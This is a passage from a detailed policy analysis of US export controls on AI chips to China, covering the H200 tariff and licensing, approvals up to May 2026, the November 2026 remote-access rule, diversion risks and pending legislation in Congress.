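A seller may be able to avoid the duty entirely by bringing H200s into a foreign-trade zone, which customs law treats as outside the country for tariff purposes, testing them there and then exporting them. The duty falls due only when an importer enters goods "for consumption," the customs term for releasing them into the American market. The proclamation imposes it on chips that leave such a zone for that market, but not on those exported from the zone to another country. BIS could prevent this by making payment a condition of each license, but the charge would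 then look more like a license fee, which the law forbids.

### Chips covered by only one of the two measures

BIS set upper limits for case-by-case review: a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The tariff has lower limits as well. A chip owes it only if it falls within one of these ranges:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, and bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
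- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

The last chip in the table is invented.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review for China | 25% tariff if imported for resale abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | about 4,000 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
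| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Invented chip | 21,050 | 6,000 | No | Yes |

Like the H200, an H100 bound for China has to pass through the United States, but its seller owes no tariff under the proclamation, so the government earns nothing from licensing it. As CNAS had expected, the approvals up to May 2026 covered only the H200 and MI325X.

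The hypothetical chip is slightly too powerful for case-by-case review, so BIS would presume denial of a license to export it to China. The seller would owe the tariff only if it imported the chip into the United States to resell in another country, and could usually avoid the tariff by shipping the chip directly to that country.

An H200 with slightly faster memory, at 5,100 gigabytes per second, would fall outside the tariff's narrow ranges and still qualify for case-by-case review. The cap on exports makes this redesign unattractive, because Nvidia would first have to sell the new version in the United States.

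### Can the government charge for exports?

The Constitution bars Congress from laying any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. The 15 percent share of H20 revenue that Trump negotiated in August 2025 was open to legal challenge under both provisions, because Nvidia was to pay it on exports and in return for licenses.

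The tariff largely avoids the ban on fees because Customs collects it from any importer whose chips fall within the ranges and are not exempt, whether or not the importer has applied to BIS for anything. A challenger could argue that sellers import the chips only to qualify for a license, but the duty still does not pay for handling an application.

The constitutional question is harder. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court explained that the Constitution's ban on export taxes covers taxes imposed on goods because of their exportation "or intended exportation." An importer owes nothing on an H200 for a large data center in Memphis but owes $6,750 on an identical one for Hangzhou because it intends to export that chip. The government also could not easily defend the 25% tariff as a fee for inspecting the chips. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court struck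 down a harbor charge on exports because it was a percentage of the cargo's value and did not reflect the services that exporters used.

The government has several answers. The duty falls on imports, which Congress may tax, and the Constitution does not require Congress to offer drawback. The duty might also apply to the Ohio importer with the 40-megawatt data center, whose chips never leave the country. A court might decide that a chip made in Taiwan and only passing through the United States is not "exported from any State" under the Constitution. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court let the president use Section 232 to charge fees on imported oil.

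Those answers make the tariff much easier to defend than the revenue share, but a court might still judge it by its substance rather than its form. Nvidia and AMD are best placed to sue because they pay the duty, but both also depend on the government for their licenses.

### The licenses granted by May 2026

License applications are normally confidential, but the 2018 export control law lets the responsible committee in Congress disclose them if it finds that secrecy is against the national interest. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used that power on November 19, 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

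A BIS summary dated May 11 shows that companies had applied to export 3,444,160 chips since December 2025 and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That is 25.5 percent of the number requested.

The committee singled out four buyers because they appear on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The table combines the committee's figures with details from Eastland and Ford.

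| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of request approved | Current listing by the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | All | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 8 percent | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | All | Since June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | All | Since June 2026 |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | | |

The entry for Tencent is doubtful. J News Network reported that Nvidia applied in December 2025 to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s, almost three times the number approved. A smaller application may have replaced that one, in which case BIS granted the later request in full.

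The other buyers received more than two thirds of the approved chips. The South China Morning Post reported in July that BIS had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At least one proposed buyer, Tesla's Shanghai operations, was not Chinese-owned, according to *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (Goel, 2026).

BIS may not have refused all of the remaining 2.56 million chips, since some applications may have been pending and companies may have withdrawn or replaced others. The largest refusals on record were for data centers outside China. BIS rejected requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). Better sources have not confirmed that number, but the decision fits the presumption of denial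 for Chinese-owned companies abroad.

### Military companies and unknown installers

The Pentagon's list restricts what the Pentagon itself may buy, as HeadTopics explains, and does not bar exports. Of the four companies, only Tencent was on the list throughout the period when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, soon withdrew that version of the list and named them again in June, after the approvals.

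Officials still had reason to look closely at these buyers, because the withdrawn list showed that the Pentagon suspected them. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who criticized the H200 rule in January, questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted "any serious national security review," according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and that officials had imposed strict conditions. The length of the review does not prove it was thorough, but BIS did cut Alibaba's request by more than nine tenths.

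The companies named to install the chips may be a greater concern than the well-known buyers. In *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, Dhar reported for *The New York Times* that many of Nvidia's applications listed Maginfra, Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies or Aivres Systems as firms that might set up the equipment in data centers. The newspaper's reporters visited the Chinese offices of Maginfra and New Matrix and found them empty. Aivres is a subsidiary of a Chinese company under US sanctions.

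The committee called such firms possible fronts for chip smuggling. It has not shown that they diverted any H200s, and Nvidia says its shipments were legal and authorized. Still, every application described the risk of diversion as low. Sellers have an interest in calling the risk low. Reporters could check an address in a day, so the address is a simple test of how carefully anyone verified that claim.

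Nvidia also applied in April to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, part of a network of companies with ties to Megaspeed, which American authorities are investigating over possible chip smuggling. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to the company.

### The Chinese government's limits

For months, the licenses led to no sales. On February 24, David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The BIS records from May still marked the licenses as approved, with no chips shipped. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few shipments" had taken place under licenses for the H200 and similar chips.

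The Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales. Dhar reported that it approved few purchases because it wanted to promote Chinese technology and distrusted the arrangement for sending the chips through the United States for a security check. China had accused Nvidia a year earlier of hiding security flaws in the H20, so a mandatory US check was unlikely to reassure it. Sending the chips through the United States allowed the US government to collect its tariff, but may also have made them harder to sell.

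In August, China began letting ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers of H200s, case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and most had to stay outside the mainland.

Beijing's requirement that Chinese companies keep most of their H200s out of the mainland conflicts with American policy, because BIS would presume denial of a license for a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia or almost anywhere else abroad. Hong Kong is one of the few places that could satisfy both governments, because it has its own customs border with the mainland and the EAR have treated it as part of China since 2020.

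About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

### How many chips Nvidia sold

Nvidia has not published the number of H200s it delivered to China, but its revenue gives a rough idea. In the quarter that ended on October 25, it earned $2.4 billion from Chinese sales of licensed data-center products in the Hopper family, which includes the H200. If all of that came from H200s at $27,000 each, it sold about 89,000:

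$2,400,000,000 ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000

Eastland and Ford put these sales at 2.2 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, which implies a total of about $109 billion. The share was below 1 percent in the previous quarter, when China first allowed purchases. Even if total revenue had been as high then, Nvidia would have sold fewer than about 40,000 H200s. At this price, Nvidia sold at most 130,000 chips over the two quarters, or 15 percent of the number BIS had approved by May. The real figure could be higher if buyers paid less per chip, or lower if the revenue included other equipment.

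This is hard to reconcile with the report of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16.2 billion, several times what Nvidia earned from these sales. Nvidia or its distributors may have moved unsold stock there, hoping that Beijing would relent. The reported number may also be wrong.

On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent.

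### Did the sales reduce American supply?

Making a chip uses up factory time and memory whether or not the chip ever reaches a customer in China, so the low number of deliveries does not prove that the US-supply test worked.

Nvidia could have filled all of its estimated Chinese sales from the roughly 700,000 unsold H200s it had in late 2025. In that case, the deliveries themselves would have cost American buyers almost nothing. But Nvidia also made about 250,000 new H200s for China, by IFP's estimate. If the supply of memory was fixed, the stacks in those chips could have gone into as many as 187,500 B200s:

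250,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 187,500

That upper limit is about 5 percent of the 3.6 million Blackwells on order in late 2025. The loss would have been just as large even if all the new H200s were still in a Hong Kong warehouse.

The number of approvals was very close to CNAS's estimate of the export cap, which provides some evidence about the cap. BIS may have stopped approving exports at that point and divided the allowance among Chinese buyers, which could explain why Alibaba got so little of what it wanted. Security concerns about Alibaba would explain the cut equally well. The committee's figures for individual companies combine H200s and MI325Xs, even though each product has its own cap.

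To judge whether BIS enforced the test of American supply, an outsider would need the evidence Nvidia and AMD submitted with their applications, the production dates of the exported chips and the delivery dates of American orders. BIS would also have to explain its refusals, because the published totals don't distinguish applications rejected to protect American customers from those rejected because of a buyer's military ties.

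## November 2026: licenses for remote access and for countries with a diversion risk

Few of the H200s that BIS licensed in 2026 had reached Chinese companies by autumn, but those companies could rent the same chips, or better ones, in other countries. BIS closed much of this route on November 19, 2026, with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule requires a license for covered chips in foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires a license for shipments of covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

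BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. In *News and Updates* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for an agency to describe its own rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that officials had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

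### How much computing power China rented

IFP estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports IFP's estimate of the total as the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them rented. IFP expected the rented amount to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, nearly a third of a projected 8.8 million. It made that forecast before BIS issued the rule.

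The rented chips therefore gave China more computing power than the roughly 880,000 chips BIS had approved for export by May, and Chinese developers were already using the rented ones. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the rented share lower, at about a fifth of China's total computing power. But it estimated that rented chips made up a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, because they are in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. These figures are rough. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of the total at more than a third.

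The research group Epoch AI tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the computing capacity at those sites.

Chinese companies rented partly because BIS would not let them equip their own sites. According to ChinaTalk, which cited the House committee's records, BIS returned ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia without action, rather than formally refusing them.

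Renting from a company with no Chinese parent, by contrast, was lawful. BIS's May 2025 guidance treated training AI models for Chinese companies only as a red flag, a warning sign that a supplier has to look into, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Wall Street Journal blamed the gap on the decision to shelve the AI Diffusion Rule, but renting had also been lawful before that rule, which would have restricted it only in part.

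### The limit of 12 million TPP

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier needs a license to send covered chips or servers to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS uses the headquarters test to decide which companies are Chinese, so a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. The control applies in the same way to companies from Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5.

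For the H100 and H200, which have the same TPP, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can rent up to 757 of these chips to Chinese customers without exceeding the limit. For Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, the limit is about 333 chips. H20s apparently do not count toward the limit, because they fall outside the classifications that the control covers.

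At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the scale of training that worried BIS in 2025. The limit leaves Chinese customers enough computing power for experiments and modest services. ChinaTalk noted that it is low enough to cover large sites that only run trained models. The limit is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that the Diffusion Rule would have let most buyers import without a license, although that figure counted chips delivered and the new limit counts the capacity that Chinese customers can use.

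Lawyers disagree about whose use counts toward the limit. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all the covered companies receive at a site. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a single company, and advises data centers to track it for each customer group. If a data center in Tokyo rents 400 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese startups, together they use 19 million TPP, which is well over the limit. But each uses only 6.3 million, so on Katten's reading the site may need no license.

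An operator cannot get around the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources or workloads "as a unified whole," and a digital connection is enough to link them. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s from each of five operators with unconnected sites. It could not train one large model across them, because training needs fast connections between chips, but each site could run its own copy of a finished model. If the company's software then sent each user to the least busy site, BIS might argue that the five sites were linked.

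### Indirect customers and chips already installed

The license requirement also covers computing power that a Chinese company uses through someone else. If a French software company rents 2,000 H200s in Paris to train a model for a bank in Shanghai, the rule applies because the work is for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a passage that also includes customers "providing SI models to a D:5 company." (SI stands for "super intelligence," the term BIS now uses in place of artificial intelligence.) A broad reading could include a European developer that trains a model for the general market and sells one subscription to a Chinese-owned carmaker. BIS will have to explain how much of that developer's computing power counts.

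Earlier controls mostly depended on what a seller knew when it shipped a chip. Under the new section, a data center that bought H200s in 2024 for a Malaysian bank needs a license if it later reassigns them to Alibaba. BIS considers that change of use an in-country transfer, even though the chips don't move, and whoever has them must get the license. A supplier that ships chips without a license must tell the recipient about this requirement in writing.

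Data centers that American companies run abroad have to follow the same limit. In early November, after US officials expressed concern, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, according to ChinaTalk. Even if the chips were only H100s, the lease was more than 130 times the limit that BIS published two weeks later.

The rule doesn't cover a Chinese company renting servers in Virginia, because the chips never leave the United States and there is no export to license. ChinaTalk expected BIS to address this. Until it does, the company can lawfully rent more computing power in Virginia than in Johor without anyone applying for a license.

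### What suppliers must find out

Nvidia, or a server maker that buys from it, has to get information on how a data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies in China directly or indirectly own or control them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

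These checks are wider than the headquarters test. A Singapore startup may have no Chinese parent even if its largest shareholder is a Shanghai fund with 40 percent of the shares, but the supplier is still expected to find out about the fund. Holland & Knight thought BIS was stretching the idea of a parent to include control as well as ownership.

BIS reviews applications case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh. It expects about 100 more applications a year. BIS can also tell individual companies by letter that they need a license, as it did with Nvidia and the H20 in April 2025.

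### Ninety days for existing customers

A data center that already provided "significant" computing power to Chinese companies when the rule came out must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to keep doing so. BIS did not define "significant," but the law firm alert *BIS Interim Final Rule* (A&O Shearman, 2026) considered it reasonable to assume that it means more than 12 million TPP.

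Operators must have the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) pointed out that BIS did not explain what happens to an operator that applied in December and is still waiting in late February. Operators that continue without a license face "future export restrictions," which could stop them from buying more American chips. The Wall Street Journal also listed fines and criminal charges, but those would require a violation, and it is not obvious what violation an existing customer would commit by continuing to use the same chips.

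The Wall Street Journal reported that several operators in Southeast Asia had already written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American export controls changed.

### The exemption for recommender systems

No license is needed if the data center provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system," such as software that chooses the next video in an app or suggests products in an online shop. BIS requires that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of TPP and its own checks to BIS.

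ByteDance runs recommender systems for TikTok on an enormous scale and also develops advanced AI models. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one technology company with a short-video platform, and ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance. The same H200 can be used both to rank videos and to train a chatbot. A company that rents out servers often cannot see what software a customer runs, so it cannot verify that the customer is only ranking videos. Chris McGuire warned that a broad interpretation could turn the exemption into an enormous loophole.

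Katten also noticed that BIS's introduction to the regulation contradicts the exemption for recommender systems. BIS wrote there that operators serving these systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license. If the introduction is right, the exemption helps existing operators very little.

### BIS's new reading of an older rule

In the same introduction, BIS reinterpreted the headquarters test. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send covered chips anywhere "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Many companies took this to apply only if the Chinese company received or owned the chips. BIS now says the requirement also applies if a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or rents more than half of the data center's computing power. It maintains that the requirement "has never been limited" to buyers and recipients, and advises companies that violated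 it to report themselves.

The table applies both tests to data centers in Japan, each with one Chinese customer.

| H100s at the site | Rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | New limit of 12 million | Older rule as BIS now reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 (7%) | 11.1 million | Not exceeded | Does not apply |
| 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | 47.5 million | License, case-by-case review | Does not apply |
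| 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 95.0 million | License, case-by-case review | License required |
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 9.5 million | Not exceeded | License required |

BIS normally presumes denial under the older rule. A small site with one main Chinese tenant could therefore have more difficulty getting a license than a large site that rents five times as many chips to a Chinese company.

BIS's statement that the requirement always meant this is hard to reconcile with its guidance of May 2025. That guidance described training for Chinese companies mainly as a red flag, which would have been strange if suppliers had needed a license for every data center with a majority Chinese user since 2023. Operators still take a serious risk if they ignore the new reading. Much of the infrastructure in Malaysia and its neighbors was built for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to the Wall Street Journal,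 so companies there have to decide whether to report themselves for something they thought was legal.

### Five more countries, and separate terms for the UAE

The second main requirement is a license to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers all five to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." About 40 other countries already had such a requirement. BIS judges applications case by case and considers how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

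Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the new requirement has no general exemption for small orders, so even a Malaysian university that wants eight H200s needs a license.

The supplier does not need this license if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. It only has to file monthly reports listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review (2026). Taken literally, the exemption would also cover an American subsidiary of a Chinese group, since the subsidiary's own headquarters are in the United States, but the headquarters test would still require a license because of its parent.

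In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into Country Group A:5, which consists of close US partners, and approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive covered chips without a license. The license requirement for covered chips normally doesn't apply to A:5 countries, so BIS had to name the UAE separately in November to keep a requirement for all other recipients there. BIS presumes approval of their applications.

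| Recipient of H200s | License needed because of location or ownership | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned company in Malaysia | No, but monthly reports | |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| Approved company in the UAE | No | |
| Other Emirati company in the UAE | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Swiss company in Switzerland | No | |
| Chinese-owned company in any of these countries | Yes | Presumption of denial |

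The limit on renting to Chinese companies applies to every recipient in the table, including the approved ones in the UAE.

### Megaspeed and the risk of diversion

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows why BIS worries about buyers that have no obvious Chinese parent. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of the company, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk. It once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia.

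If each chip cost $40,000 including its share of a server, $7.5 billion would buy roughly 190,000 chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so 68.4 megawatts would run about 49,000. The difference does not prove that any chips are missing, because Megaspeed may also have used other sites. Officials can make this comparison only if they have records of both purchases and electricity use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centers there would have to disclose both.

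A company like Megaspeed now needs a license for any covered chip it buys in Singapore or Malaysia, so BIS can ask about its owners and customers before the chips arrive. The license is less useful for tracking the chips afterward. In December 2025, an American officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to verify a company's servers and was shown dummies bearing stickers peeled from the real servers, according to an indictment described by the Wall Street Journal. Prosecutors allege that company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China.

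Trade statistics suggest a much larger total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI called the gap consistent with smuggling but not proof of it, because such gaps can have innocent causes, such as goods that only pass through a port. Epoch AI's separate study, *Chip smuggling*, gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

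Public documents in China also mention chips that BIS never approved. A planned computing center in Fujian province is to use H100s, according to Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion*, though BIS had licensed none for China by May. The developers evidently expected to get H100s, but they may never do so.

### Chip factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule

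BIS also tightened the checks that manufacturers make on chip designers. Under the January 2025 presumption, a manufacturer could clear an advanced chip through a trusted count of its transistors. BIS has now largely closed that route for designers that are based or have a parent company in China, the five newly added countries or other countries that raise security concerns. These designers generally have to be on BIS's approved list or qualify temporarily as authorized designers. Manufacturers also need a license to ship upper-tier chips to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

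The change also affects phone chips, which usually have fewer than 30 billion transistors. A factory could previously clear a Chinese phone maker's processor by counting its transistors, but without the count it has to presume that the processor is a data-center chip. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so they depend on already being on the approved list.

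Finally, BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing a year and a half earlier. The repeal removed the national quotas, the exemption for small orders and the special status for vetted data centers from the EAR. A Swiss or Polish company can again buy any number of H200s without a license, provided it has no Chinese parent and stays within the limit on renting. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule because without it the new limit would not apply to many of the data centers it is meant to cover.

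The repeal ended the conflict the GAO had criticized between the written rule and the announced policy. It does not clearly protect companies that shipped chips without the required license while the old rule was in force.

### Does the rule favor American customers?

BIS did not write the remote-access limit as an allocation rule. The limit sets no quota for American customers and no order of priority. Unlike the January rule on the H200, it does not require BIS to ask whether any American order is late. If Alibaba loses a lease in Johor, a Japanese or French company may take it over.

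American companies are still the most likely replacements for Chinese customers. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told the Wall Street Journal that only American companies could match the demand that had come from China. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had about $2.5 billion in hardware at the start of 2026, probably now needs a license to keep serving ByteDance, a major customer. In September it signed FriendliAI, a San Francisco company, and it wants American companies to make up at least 70 percent of its customers by mid-2027.

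If all the rented computing power became available, it would equal about a million H100s, more than twice the computing power of the 187,500 B200s that American buyers could, at most, have lost to H200 production for China. This rule may therefore do more for American supply than the rule BIS wrote to protect that supply, though only for customers willing to use servers in Southeast Asia. By early December, Bloomberg had reported unused capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, and industry sources had told the Wall Street Journal that operators might have to cut their prices. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data-center company that provides infrastructure to Alibaba, gave up a deposit and canceled a $49 million land purchase the day after the rule took effect.

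The exemption in the five countries comes closer to giving exempt buyers real priority. Suppose Nvidia has 5,000 B200s ready to ship to Johor, and both Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company want them. The Malaysian company has to wait for BIS to approve a license, while Nvidia can ship to Microsoft immediately and report the sale the next month. When chips are scarce, Nvidia has an obvious reason to serve Microsoft first.

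The new exemption helps American companies without necessarily bringing chips to the United States. The January rule, by contrast, protects only customers who will use their chips domestically. The startup in Ohio benefits from the exemption only if it rents from Microsoft. When BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule, it also dropped the condition that large American cloud companies with universal status keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. They may now put any share of it in Malaysia, even if American customers are waiting.

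The agreement with the UAE is closer to an exchange, because the UAE has promised matching investments in American data centers. BIS (2026) described the UAE's access to chips as granted "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout." But BIS did not attach a test like the one in the H200 rule, so it is unclear how anyone would notice if the UAE's orders delayed American ones.

### Does BIS have the authority?

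BIS had long advised that a cloud company needs no license to sell computing capacity because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." WilmerHale, which quotes this guidance, says the new rule appears to expand BIS's authority to cover a service that foreign companies provide.

BIS's strongest argument is that it still regulates the chips. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. By that definition, a data center that switches 1,000 H200s from a Malaysian bank to Alibaba has transferred them. BIS has also restricted chips based on their use since 2022, when it began requiring licenses for chips going into Chinese supercomputers. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls."

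That argument works well for new shipments and changes of customer, but it is much weaker for contracts already running before November 19, because the use of those chips does not change when the 90 days end. WilmerHale observed that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licenses for existing customers would lift.

BIS's critics can also point to its support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 export control law to items that foreign users access through cloud computing. Congress has not enacted the bill, and WilmerHale inferred from BIS's support that the agency had thought it needed new legislation. This is weak evidence at most, since an agency may also ask for explicit authority to avoid a lawsuit. But a law that covered remote access itself could also apply to rented servers in Virginia, which BIS cannot easily treat as exports.

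Courts may not settle the question soon. The 2018 law exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging federal regulations, so the argument might first come up as a defense, after BIS penalizes a data center for serving a Chinese customer. Few operators will want to test the argument, since BIS can cut them off from American chips in the meantime.

### Will BIS enforce it?

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department must decide on licenses and punish violations. ChinaTalk noted that critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling action against diversion. The Vanguard USA reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the rule came out, amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. He returned 11 days later with President Trump's help. Neither event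 changes the regulation, but officials review applications case by case without published criteria, so they can approve almost everything or almost nothing.

BIS also has few people to check on data centers. In 2025 it had eight export-control officers stationed abroad, only one of them in Southeast Asia. According to the Wall Street Journal, the total is due to reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money, with new posts in Malaysia and Thailand. Even a small staff may be enough for the biggest sites, such as the three large data centers in Johor, because they are hard to hide and their owners want to keep buying Nvidia chips. Small operators and intermediaries are harder to police, and there are many more of them.

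ChinaTalk's model estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's most advanced clusters by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If the effect is roughly proportional, a six-month delay would require stopping somewhat more than half of that computing power. Reuters has already reported that Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, postponed model releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

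Strict enforcement of the limit could also increase smuggling. Industry officials told the Wall Street Journal that some small companies with only Chinese customers might earn more by disappearing and sending their chips to China than by looking for new tenants. American officers can ask to visit a server in Johor, but they are far less likely to find it once it is in China.

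## 2026 in Congress: putting the supply test and the chip ban into law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can withdraw its January rule on the H200 and its November rule on remote access without asking Congress. During 2026, lawmakers from both parties promoted three bills that would limit this discretion. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and require the Commerce Department to confirm that US supply is adequate before licensing sales of weaker ones. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

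On December 3, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to put all three measures into the final National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). As of December 5, none was law.

### Why lawmakers wanted a statute

The Trump administration had suspended the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release. It had banned the H20, allowed it again three months later, and then agreed to license the far stronger H200. As Khawam observed, the United States had long treated national security controls as non-negotiable, while this administration used them as a tool of trade policy. A statute would bind BIS until it expired or Congress changed it.

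President Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a ban would change little at first. It is meant to stop him or a later president from changing course. The Business Times commentary *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* described the bills as turning export controls from a bargaining chip into law that no president could trade away "over dinner."

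Lawmakers also distrusted how Commerce applied its own rules. Nvidia had relayed Chinese buyers' edits to the H200 license conditions to the US government. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had asked the company's top lawyer to do so, according to a congressional summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. On December 1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China.

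### The House bill: 30 days to object

Representative Brian Mast's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 2 on January 21. Its main procedure comes from the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed congressional review of major weapons sales since 1976.

At least 30 days before approving a license to send H200s or similar chips to China, or 60 days around the summer recess, Commerce would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. During that time, Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature.

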